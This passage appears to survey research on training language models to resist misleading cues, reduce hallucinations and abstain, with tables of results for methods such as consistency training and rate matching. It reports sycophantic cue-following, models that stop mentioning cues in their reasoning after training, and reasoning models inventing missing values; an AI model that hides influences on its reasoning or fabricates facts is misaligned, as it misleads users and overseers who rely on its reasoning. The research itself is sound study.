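| Sentence at the end, familiar false answers | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Sentence at the beginning, new false answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training raised the model's score by almost 36 points when the added sentences were familiar and by 5 points when they were altered, although both tests used the same type of attack. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), a follow-up, produced more robust models by making the added sentences in the training data much more varied. The position and variety of misleading text in training data still matter for the far larger language models that developers now train to resist misleading cues.

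### Training on the model's own uncued answers

Chua and colleagues call their defense *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT). It has three steps, shown here with a question about how an oil spill affects plants:

1. The model answers the plain question, reasoning step by step. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, reasons that oil spills typically reduce the available nutrients, and chooses A.
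2. A program adds a cue that points to a randomly chosen option, such as B. Before training, this cue leads GPT-3.5 to argue that oil can break down and increase the nutrients, and to choose B.
3. Fine-tuning makes the recorded reasoning, which ends in A, more probable as a response to the cued question.

If y is the recorded response and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives it to prompt x, the loss for one example is

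$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{cued}})$$

The program picks the option at random, so the cue is sometimes right. If the cue were always wrong, the model could learn to reject whatever the user suggests. The recorded answer can also be wrong, and BCT then trains the model to repeat its own mistake.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such examples, all with a suggested answer as the cue, mixed with 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions. Half of the cued examples had step-by-step reasoning and half had direct answers. Training on direct answers alone reduced the effect of held-out cues on the model's step-by-step reasoning by 30%, compared with 37% for training on both formats.

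### Three figures from one experiment

The next table gives the results for the trained cue and eight held-out ones. Most rows show the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model chooses the wrong option that the cue points to. The rows for "Are you sure?" and option order show the share of answers that change. The control is the copy trained without cues.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT | Reduction by BCT |
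|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 | 86% |
| Same question shown earlier with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 | 71% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 66% |
| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 | 59% |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 58% |
| Examples that judge bets by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 | 27% |
| Wrong answer planted in the model's earlier turn | 33 | 32 | 25 | 26% |
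| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 11% |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 | 5% |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43 | 38 | 27 | 37% |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86%. It reduced the effect of held-out cues by 37% on average, and by 5% for the held-out cue on which it did worst. The control, which was trained without cues, accounts for part of each reduction. It lowered the average effect of held-out cues by 12%, so BCT's advantage over the control on those cues is closer to 29% than to 37%. BCT did no better than the control when the cue was the order of the options.

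Variety in the training cues mattered a lot. Training on only one wording of the suggested answer, instead of many paraphrases, led to a 20% reduction on held-out cues, not far above the control's 12%.

As with image corruptions, how similar two cues look to a person is a poor guide to whether training transfers between them. A planted earlier answer and an example with a wrong label both present a specific wrong answer as correct, much as the trained cue does, but BCT reduced the effect of the first by 26% and the second by 71%. Chua and colleagues also saw no obvious pattern, though they suggest reasons for the two weakest results. A wrong argument may lead the model to copy faulty steps instead of fixing on an answer, and the order of the options adds no text that the model could learn to ignore.

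### Matching rates instead of text

BCT performed worse when the training cue was an argument for a wrong option. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models this way and tested them with six kinds of cue on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. BCT greatly reduced the effect of the trained cue on both models. But on GPT-OSS 20B, it gave no average improvement on the five held-out cues, mainly because the model became more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted in its earlier turn.

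They proposed an alternative called *rate matching*, which uses reinforcement learning and looks only at how often the model picks the cued option. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. Call the two rates p_cue and p_plain. Each answer to the cued question then earns the reward

$$r = -(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{plain}})\,(T - p_{\text{cue}})$$

where T is 1 if the answer is the cued option and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model picks the cued option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Training therefore makes cue-following answers rarer. As the rates approach each other the rewards shrink to zero, so the model has no incentive to avoid the cued option altogether.

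Rate matching reduced the effect of the trained cue less than BCT did. On held-out cues, it matched BCT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and did better on GPT-OSS 20B, where it lowered the average effect. The experiment does not isolate the reason. One plausible explanation is that BCT can lower its loss by learning the exact wording of responses to argument-laden prompts, while rate matching rewards only a change in the model's choice, however the model arrives at it. The advantage may be fragile, since the two methods gave comparable held-out reductions when Imran and colleagues trained on two kinds of cue instead of one.

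BCT has a clearer effect on whether the models mention the cue. It trains them to copy responses to prompts without cues. Those responses never mention a cue, so training on them discourages the model from mentioning one even when it determines the answer. Imran and colleagues looked only at questions where adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the cued option. On these questions, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT, for both trained and held-out cues. A control trained without cues kept mentioning them at about the original rate, so the consistency objective caused the change. This makes some of the remaining failures harder to find by checking a model's reasoning for signs of outside influence.

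Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any held-out cue, and on GPT-OSS 20B it raised average mentions of those cues. But it reduced mentions of the trained cue on that model, so rewarding only the final choice does not guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

Rate matching takes a lot of computation. Imran and colleagues needed only 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but had to generate 256 answers to each, or 16,384 in all. The size of the benefit is uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment at one of the original learning rates, the cue used in training switched the model's answer on 36% of questions, down from 65% before training. In the logs that Imran and colleagues released, the rate after training was about 14%. The training lasts only 16 steps, so results may vary a lot between runs, and a difference in how Gupta and colleagues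 loaded the trained weights may have hidden part of the effect.

### Four methods trained on the same cue

Differences between papers in models, data and tests make it difficult to compare defenses, so Gupta and colleagues trained four of them on the same 1,213 questions. Besides BCT and rate matching, they included two methods that work on the inside of the model:

- Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the numbers that each layer passes on resemble those for the same prompt without the cue.
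- Attention consistency training (AttCT) does the same for the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words.

The training cue was always a suggested answer placed before the question. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a cue makes the model switch from a correct answer to the wrong option named in the cue. The held-out figure is an average over five other types of cue.

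| Training | Gemma-2-2B: trained cue (%) | Gemma-2-2B: held-out cues | Llama-3.1-8B: trained cue | Llama-3.1-8B: held-out cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| Control without cues | 23.7 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| Rate matching | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

Every method worked better on the trained cue than on the held-out ones. On Llama, the held-out figure was 42.1% both with and without BCT, while the control rose to 54.5%. Training against the cue therefore probably did transfer to the held-out cues, but only enough to offset harm caused by the fine-tuning itself. A developer would end up with a model no more resistant to new cues than before.

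The averages also don't show that BCT can make a model more resistant to one cue and less resistant to another. On Llama, BCT reduced switching after a planted earlier answer from 75% to 58% but raised it after an argument for a wrong option from 51% to 74%. The argument cue also became more effective on Gemma. Imran and colleagues found harm in the other direction, with BCT against arguments making planted answers more effective. A developer who trains against either cue should therefore test the other.

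Rate matching has the best results throughout, but part of its success on Gemma is spurious. The trained Gemma model answered D on 54% of questions that had no cue, and a preference for one answer can look like resistance to cues. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues shifted the original model's preferences toward D by a similar amount before comparing the two. After this correction, rate matching's improvement on held-out cues was close to BCT's on Gemma, but it kept a clear lead on Llama.

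### When the cue moves

BCT as Chua and colleagues designed it varies the position of the cue. Gupta and colleagues kept it before the question in training, because ACT learns only from the part of the prompt that follows the cue. They then put the same cues in four places and measured how much of the original cue following each method removed. The results for Llama were:

| Method | Before the question, as in training (%) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
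|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Rate matching | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

A negative number means that the model followed the cue more often than before training. ACT nearly eliminated the trained cue's influence when it appeared at the start of the prompt, but barely changed the influence of the same words at the end. Changing the wording mattered much less than moving the cue. When the cue came before the options, wordings that were not used in training lost about as much influence as those that were.

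Cues near the end of a prompt also have a stronger effect on the original model, which might make them harder to defend against. To control for this, Gupta and colleagues compared only combinations of wording and position that the original model followed at similar rates. ACT still removed 82% of cue following when the cue came before the options, compared with 17% when it came after them.

The order in which a language model processes text probably explains much of this for ACT and AttCT. The model's internal state at each word depends only on that word and earlier ones. Both methods correct how a cue at the start changes the model's processing of the question that follows. A cue at the end cannot change that processing, so there is no change for them to correct.

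Rate matching depends less on the cue's position, at least on Llama. It also seemed to hold up on Gemma, where it removed 54% of cue following when the cue came just after the options. But that figure fell to 18% under a stricter count that gives no advantage to always answering D.

### Right cues lose as much influence as wrong ones

Because users' suggestions are sometimes right, Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models answered wrongly without a cue and added a cue naming either the correct answer or another wrong option. Before training, Llama followed the correct cue on 66% of these questions and the wrong cue on 57%. After ACT, the figures were 18% and 15%. On Gemma, BCT reduced them from 62% and 57% to 6% and 5%. On both models, each of the four methods reduced the influence of correct and wrong cues by about the same amount when the cue came before the options.

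This follows from the four training objectives, all of which a model can satisfy perfectly by ignoring the cue. Even when the cue in a BCT example was right, the recorded answer often disagreed with it, because the model had answered the question wrongly without the cue. This happened for 144 of the 239 correct cues in Gemma's training data.

Whether ignoring cues is a fault depends on how often they are right in practice. The training cues named the correct answer 20% of the time, no better than a guess among four options, so ignoring them was the right policy on that data. A real user who writes "I believe the answer is B" may well be right much more often. Even without reasons, that remark is useful to a model that would otherwise guess. Tests that contain only wrong cues cannot show whether a model has stopped using helpful ones, and a model that ignores every cue scores best on them.

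Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by changing the answers it trains on. One variant kept a recorded answer only if it was correct. When the recorded answer was wrong but the cue pointed to the correct one, the variant used the correct one instead. Another variant sampled training answers on the assumption that the cue had a set probability of being right. Both variants preserved more of the influence of correct cues, but also more of the influence of wrong ones, so in effect they only weakened BCT.

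### The same attention heads before and after training

An *attention head* is a component that brings information from earlier words into the model's processing of the current one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, searched for the heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. They ran a model on a prompt with a cue but replaced the output of selected heads with their output on the same prompt without the cue, a technique called *patching*. If this restored the correct answer, those heads had carried the cue's influence. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching eight heads corrected 69–92% of the errors that four types of cue had caused, while patching eight random heads corrected at most 8%.

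In the comparison of the four consistency methods, patching the known heads corrected 60–91% of the trained models' remaining errors, compared with 65% on Llama and 82% on Gemma before training. Patching random heads corrected at most 12%. So the cues that still worked after training mostly worked through the same heads.

Training a model against one cue only partly weakens other cues that pass through the same attention heads, probably because the training mostly changes earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues copied the attention weights of the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the shared heads was enough to reproduce 49–73% of the corrected answers, while copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to reduce what reaches the shared heads from one kind of cue in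 one part of the prompt, so other cues can still reach them.

Other measurements also suggest that models represent cues differently before producing an answer. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied seven types of cue in five families of models. For each cue, they compared a model's internal state when it followed the cue with its state when it resisted, and called the average difference the cue's *direction*. Moving the internal state against this direction corrected 7–20% of the errors, compared with under 5% for a random direction. The overlap between different cues' directions varied from model to model. On Llama, a suggested answer and a planted earlier answer had roughly opposite directions, so a change that weakens the effect of one could strengthen the effect of the other. These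 separate directions are compatible with the shared heads if the same heads carry different signals for different cues.

A defense aimed at the route a cue takes to the answer would probably work on more types of cue, but it too would block correct suggestions along with wrong ones. In the circuit study, Gupta and colleagues cut the attention that Gemma-2-2B paid to a suggested answer to a tenth of its normal strength. This removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions had added and 76% of the accuracy that correct ones had added. The method also requires knowing which words are the cue. Without any intervention, when a user said they knew nothing about the topic and were almost certainly wrong, then named an option, the same model chose that option on 71% of questions, compared with 14% without the remark.

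The two studies of the models' internals disagree about where cue following comes from. The circuit study found that most *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants, often follow cues in plain text, through heads that exist before assistant training. The study of directions found that most base models almost never switched to a cued answer, and attributed most of the problem to later training. The circuit study explains this result better, because base models do badly when a prompt is formatted as a chat and so have few correct answers to abandon.

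The circuit study also found that about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, were enough to make a Llama base model follow cues in chat format as much as a fully trained assistant does. So further training can weaken a defense even when it contains nothing misleading. In the comparison of consistency methods, 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning raised cue following in every model. Gemma trained with BCT switched its answer 12% of the time before this fine-tuning and 19% after when given the cue it had been trained to resist. The original model's rate rose from 49% to 59%, so most of the protection survived.

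### Failed predictions and limits

Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true. These included the two central predictions, that every method would reduce the influence of correct cues and that the known heads would still account for the remaining errors on Llama. They also predicted that every method would weaken sharply when the cue came after the options, but rate matching on Llama held up too well. They expected BCT to transfer best on Gemma, and it did not. Several other predictions passed or failed by less than the margin of error.

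Gupta and colleagues' least successful prediction was that ACT and AttCT would reduce certain heads' attention to the trained cue by at least 30%. It fell by only 11–14%. There is strong evidence that the shared heads remain in use, but the account of how training weakens a cue before it reaches them is more tentative.

The experiment covers two small models that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. BCT and rate matching were designed for models that reason before answering, and reasoning can change the result. In the circuit study, it reduced how often Tulu-3-8B, an open model built on Llama, followed misleading cues, from 84% to 10% on arithmetic and from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. A model can check arithmetic by redoing it, which it can't do for a fact it is unsure of. The position effect and the loss of correct cues may therefore be smaller on problems that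 a model can work out by reasoning.

### Varying where the cue appears

The simplest remedy for a defense tied to one cue position is to train on several. When Gupta and colleagues spread the training cues over all four positions, BCT removed 93% of Gemma's cue following for cues at the end of the prompt, up from 18%. For cues at the start, the share removed fell by only 5 percentage points. The training also transferred better to new types of cue, which misled the model on 29% of questions instead of 42%.

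On Llama, the same change raised the reduction for cues at the end of the prompt from −21% to 55%, but lowered it for cues at the start from 72% to 38%. Held-out cues misled the model on 35% of questions, compared with 42% after ordinary BCT. On both models, correct cues lost influence along with wrong ones, so varying the position broadened the defense without making the models better at telling correct cues from wrong ones.

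Training on the response alone worked even better on Gemma, the only model on which Gupta and colleagues tried it. Their standard version of BCT also trains the model to predict the words of the prompt. The response-only version reduced errors on held-out cues to 19%, the lowest figure for any method on that model. It also removed 85% of cue following when the cue came at the end of the prompt, even though every training cue came at the start. However, this version also used a learning rate ten times higher and no general instruction data, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

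### Cues that are right half the time

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on questions that came with a claim about the majority's opinion, such as "90% of people choose X". The claim was right in half of the training examples. The model always received a reward for a correct answer, with a bonus only when the claim was wrong. It was penalized for following a wrong claim.

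The proportion of correct and wrong claims in training matters. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, only on wrong claims, it became very good at resisting them but also began to reject correct ones. The share of its answers that stayed the same after a correct claim fell from 90% to 71%. With an even mixture of correct and wrong claims, it stayed at 90%. An even mixture is neutral here because the questions have two options, so a claim that is right half the time is no better than a guess. With four options, such a claim would be right twice as often as a guess, and a model would have reason to follow it when unsure.

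The table shows accuracy on the main test, with no cue and with three kinds of wrong cue. Of the three, only the majority claim appeared in training. The supervised version trained on the same data, with correct reasoning as the target.

| Qwen3-4B | No cue (%) | Majority claim | Appeal to authority | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0 | 70.1 | 73.1 | 45.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 80.5 | 74.2 | 80.5 |
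| Reinforcement learning | 84.4 | 83.3 | 75.6 | 85.0 |

Accuracy under distraction rose by 39 points, even though the cue was absent from training. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 35 of those points, so the reward explains only a small part of the gain. On a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, supervised fine-tuning reduced accuracy without a cue from 84% to 52%, while reinforcement learning caused no comparable drop.

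The evidence for transfer to appeals to authority is mixed. On this test, accuracy rose by 2.5 points with the cue and by 7.4 points without it, so the cue lowered the trained model's accuracy by more than it had lowered the original's. The results were much better on two other sets of questions, where accuracy under a wrong appeal to authority rose by 9 points on medical questions and 16.5 on everyday situations, while accuracy without a cue rose by 2 and 5. The training did not help with the order of the options, a kind of bias on which BCT also failed. When the correct answer came second, accuracy fell from 48% to 41%.

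Wang and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train a control model on the same questions without cues, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model getting better at the questions.

### Learning when to be persuaded

An even mixture of right and wrong cues keeps a model from rejecting every suggestion, but it doesn't teach the model which ones to accept. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained directly for this skill. They had two small models debate trivia questions and recorded several possible replies at each turn. Each reply earned a point if it gave the correct answer, plus a point for every correct answer later in the conversations that followed from it. Preference tuning then made the higher-scoring reply more probable. In half of the training pairs the better reply resisted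 a wrong claim, and in the other half it accepted a correction.

They compared this balanced training with training on only one kind of pair. The next table shows Llama-3.1-70B's results on new debates of the same form.

| Training | Keeps a correct answer (%) | Accepts a correct answer after a wrong one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
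| Acceptance only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training only on resistance nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept a correction. It also did not make the model better at keeping correct answers, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Balanced training improved both abilities. It also had the best overall score on two smaller models, although it made one of them, Mistral-7B, slightly less willing to accept corrections than before.

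The balanced training also helped against other forms of pressure. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the trained model's stayed at 73%. In a separate test where an adversary argued for false claims over several turns, the balanced training reduced the share of claims the model adopted from 61% to 23%. Training only on resistance reduced it further, to 15%, so it would look like the better defense in a test that used only false claims.

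To find out how a trained model decides, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict whether the 8-billion-parameter version would change its answer. They could do so with 96% accuracy using only the probability the model gave to its own answer and the probability it gave to the alternative. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. This works when the model can recognize a correct answer it failed to produce, but it offers less protection against a falsehood the model already finds plausible.

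### Larger models

Making a model larger does not by itself remove the problem. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, untrained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters correctly answered 73% and 75% of questions with a wrong majority claim, compared with 83% for the trained 4-billion-parameter model. Their training also helped a larger model less. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these questions from 73% to 77%, and its accuracy without a cue by 3 points.

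Training only for consistency has also had drawbacks in larger models. Gupta and colleagues describe 2026 work in which Tang and Khanna trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models toward a target equivalent to BCT's. The models became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer. The largest model trained in any of these experiments is the 70-billion-parameter model that learned both to accept corrections and to resist false claims, and its training data came entirely from debates between models about a tenth of its size.

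## Training models not to hallucinate, and which errors it reaches

Language models also give false answers to questions that contain no cue or false premise. A model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned a strong connection between two things and applied it to the wrong question. Developers usually train against such errors with *refusal tuning*, in which they collect questions the model answers wrongly and fine-tune it to respond "I don't know." They hope the model will also refuse other questions it would get wrong, but it can only do so if those errors share something with the ones in training that the model can detect.

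### Errors with and without knowledge behind them

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate two causes of error with prompts about birthplaces. Given the words "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model with no information about her may continue with "Portland", which they call an *unassociated hallucination*. Given the same words about Barack Obama, it may continue with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. They call this an *associated hallucination*. The model has learned a lot about Obama, and Chicago comes up often in text about him. The same connection would produce a correct answer to a question about where he taught law.

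To separate the two kinds, they gave LLaMA-3-8B, a small Meta model, 12,293 questions about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of a person. It answered 3,506 correctly. They then ran the model again on each question, but blocked later words' attention to the person's name. If the model was using what it had learned about the person, this should change its prediction a lot. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence

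$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

where P is the model's prediction with access to the name, Q is its prediction without it, and KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) over outcomes drawn from P. The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing. If the model gives two candidate names probabilities of 90% and 10% normally and 50% each when blocked, the divergence is about 0.15, on a scale where 1 means that the two predictions have no outcome in common.

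An error counts as associated if blocking changed the prediction more than it did for the average correct answer. By this rule, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. The threshold is fairly strict, since many correct answers must also fall below it. Some errors labeled unassociated therefore probably depended a fair amount on the person's name. The two groups are better understood as ends of a scale than as separate kinds of error.

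### Why associated errors look like correct recall

Errors were labeled associated only if they depended on the name, so that dependence is not a finding. The evidence that they resemble correct recall comes from other parts of the model. When Cheang and colleagues disturbed the model's internal state at the name or at the last word of the question, predictions changed in the same layers for correct answers and associated errors. Both disturbances affected unassociated errors much less.

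They also compared the internal states at the last word, just before the model answers. In the early layers, the states are similar for all the questions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two states point in the same direction). By layer 25, the similarity has dropped to about 0.2 both among correct answers and among associated errors, because information about each person has made the states differ. Among unassociated errors it is still about 0.5, because the model adds little information about these people and the states mostly reflect the wording that the questions share.

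This makes unassociated errors easy to detect. The standard measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector, on LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated errors (AUROC) | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the internal state at the last word | 0.93 | 0.69 |
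| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| How well known the person is | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

A model that draws on a strong false association is as confident as one that recalls a fact, and it tends to repeat the same answer when asked again. Its internal state is therefore a much better indicator of whether it is recalling something than of whether the answer is true. An AUROC of 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the internal state does differ somewhat between facts and false associations, but not enough for a reliable detector.

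The mix of errors also varies with how famous the person is. Cheang and colleagues sorted people into three groups by how often readers view their Wikipedia pages. Unassociated errors made up 94% of all answers about the least-viewed group and 34% about the most-viewed group, while associated errors made up 1% and 14%. Since users probably ask about famous people more often than obscure ones, associated errors may be more common in practice than in a random sample of people.

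### Refusal tuning on each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA-3-8B. They trained one to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, and the other to refuse 1,000 that had produced associated errors. They also trained both on 1,000 correctly answered questions with the original answers, so that the models would not refuse everything. They tested the models on 200 new questions of each kind.

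The copy trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of the questions that produced such errors, but only 28% of those that produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Since it refused questions that produced associated errors no more often than questions answered correctly, it had not learned to distinguish the two, and the 28% is not evidence of partial transfer.

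After training on associated errors, the model refused only 33% of associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. The likely reasons are that associated errors have little in common with each other, so a rule learned on some does not cover the rest, and that they resemble the correct answers the same training taught the model to keep.

An overall refusal rate alone would not show this, because it depends on the mix of errors in the test. The table applies the measured rates to three mixes. The mix for well-known people comes from the most-viewed group, and the last mix is invented.

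| Unassociated / associated errors (%) | Refused after training on unassociated errors (%) | Refused after training on associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 84 / 16 (all people in the study) | 73 | 25 |
| 71 / 29 (well-known people) | 66 | 26 |
| 20 / 80 (invented) | 39 | 31 |

For the first row, the model would refuse 0.84 × 82% + 0.16 × 28% ≈ 73% of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. On a test full of strong false associations, that share would fall to 39%, though a developer who saw only the 73% would reasonably think that the training had dealt with most hallucinations.

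The training also changes which errors remain. If the measured rates held for all 12,293 questions, the model would refuse about 6,450 errors and 1,030 correct answers. About half of the answers it still gave would be right, up from 29%. But associated errors, which confidence scores and repeated questioning fail to catch, would make up 43% of the remaining mistakes instead of 16%.

The experiment covers four kinds of short questions about people, which the model answers by completing a sentence without reasoning first. The percentages could be very different for essays or for models that can check their answers.

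### Six reasons not to answer

In the experiment on LLaMA-3-8B every question had a known answer. Other questions have no answer that a model could responsibly give, and the reasons vary. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 collections of questions into a test of whether models *abstain*, which they define broadly enough to include asking for clarification or pointing out what is wrong with the question. They group the reasons to abstain into six:

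- **Answer unknown:** nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail in the question would not help.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale information:** the answer has changed since the model's training data ended.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the material supplied lacks a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it.
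- **Underspecified intent:** the question has several readings, and the user has not indicated which one is meant.

All six call for similar behavior, but recognizing them takes different abilities. A model has to compare a question with what it knows to spot a false premise, but to notice that a math problem is missing a quantity, it has to work out what a solution would require.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested twenty models, mostly from 2024, and found that a model's ability to abstain on one kind of question implied little about its ability to abstain on another. The models abstained almost perfectly on a small collection of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on a collection of medical cases with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on their average abstention. Through the stages of Tülu 3's assistant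 training, abstention improved overall but not for underspecified contexts, and the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, made it worse. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less than the models they were built from, even on math and science. They often wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then made up the missing value and answered anyway.

### Detectors that carry over between questions

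If a model represented "this question has no answer" the same way for all six reasons, training on one reason would have a good chance of working for the others. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, looked for such a shared signal with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state after the question and before the answer. They trained each probe on one collection of questions and tested it unchanged on another. They used two collections for each of three reasons: math problems that lack a quantity, passages that lack the answer, and questions nobody knows the answer to. The table shows the range over six models.

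| Probe trained on one collection and tested on another | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Math problems to other math problems | 0.77–0.97 |
| Passages to other passages | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between math problems and one passage collection | 0.66–0.94 |
| The same pair, reading from a different layer in three of the models | 0.38–0.94 |
| Unknown answers to math problems | 0.46–0.57 |

A probe transfers well when the new questions are unanswerable for the same reason as the ones it was trained on. Transfer between missing quantities and missing passages depends heavily on the model and on the layer that the probe reads, which is a little surprising because *AbstentionBench* puts both in the same category, underspecified context. In one case the probe scored 0.38, which is worse than chance, so it tended to rate answerable questions as more likely to be unanswerable than the questions that really were.

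The last row seems to show that models represent unknown answers separately, but Kamiński and colleagues give good reasons to doubt it. That row uses SelfAware, whose answerable questions come from trivia sets, while other people wrote the unanswerable ones. The two groups therefore use different words, and a classifier that only counts words can tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe trained on SelfAware may have learned to recognize trivia, which would be useless on math.

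Removing the part of the internal state that word counts can predict raised transfer to math to 0.77–0.80 in three models but left it at 0.53–0.63 in the other three. Geometric comparisons were just as inconclusive. The direction for unknown answers looked distinct in all six models, but in none after a standard rescaling of the coordinates. The paper leaves the question open, and this evidence does not settle it.

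Even when the reason stays the same, a change in format can make a probe fail. In one test, a simulated user revealed the details of a task over several turns, and the probe had to tell when the model had enough information. Probes trained on single questions scored 0.20–0.55 in the middle and late layers of three of the four models tested, although those layers had worked best for single questions. In 74–98% of conversations, the probes judged the information sufficient one or two turns too early. Defenses against suggested answers were similarly weak when the suggestion moved to another part of the prompt.

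A probe only shows that information is present in a model, and training still might not use it or could build a new signal. But the results suggest that a developer who trains a model on problems with missing quantities can reasonably hope for improvement on other such problems, and has much less reason to expect it on questions that nobody can answer.

### False objects in pictures

Vision-language models make a similar mix of errors. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, separate three causes by asking several questions about each picture. For a baseball scene without a cap, asking about a statue tests whether the model can see. Asking whether the picture contains a baseball cap tests whether the model relies on what usually appears at baseball games. Asking about the logo on the batter's cap tests whether it rejects the false premise that the batter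 is wearing one.

They compared two preference-tuning methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model. Antidote is an earlier method that they rebuilt, and HalluVL-DPO is their own. Both use questions with true and false premises, questions about whether an object is present, and requests for descriptions. HalluVL-DPO has twice as many questions about presence, and it adds pairs in which the rejected answer gives a real object a wrong attribute, such as the wrong color. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

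| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object present | Unrelated object absent | Plausible object absent | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Antidote | 94.9 | 88.3 | 53.9 | 81.8 |
| HalluVL-DPO | 87.4 | 94.0 | 76.5 | 83.5 |

Antidote nearly solved the problem of false premises but made the model slightly worse at noticing that a plausible object is absent. So a model can learn not to accept a nonexistent cap that the user mentions in passing and still report one when asked directly. HalluVL-DPO improved the model on both, but the model also missed more objects that were present. Part of the gain came from saying "no" more often, but not all of it, since accuracy averaged over present objects and plausible absent ones rose from 77% to 82%.

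The same drawback appears in another test, where half of the questions assume something true about the picture and half assume something false. HalluVL-DPO raised the share of false premises that the model rejected from 1% to 71%, but the share of true premises it accepted fell from 100% to 76%.

To find out what each kind of training pair contributes, Khayatan and colleagues left out one kind at a time and kept the total number of pairs the same. Leaving out a kind mostly hurt performance on tests with similarly structured questions, which is the usual pattern of narrow transfer. But leaving out the pairs with wrong attributes hurt performance on every test. These pairs use the same questions as the pairs with true premises and differ only in how the rejected answer was made. The benefit therefore apparently came from the more varied and detailed mistakes in the rejected answers, which a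 model cannot avoid just by denying that an object exists.

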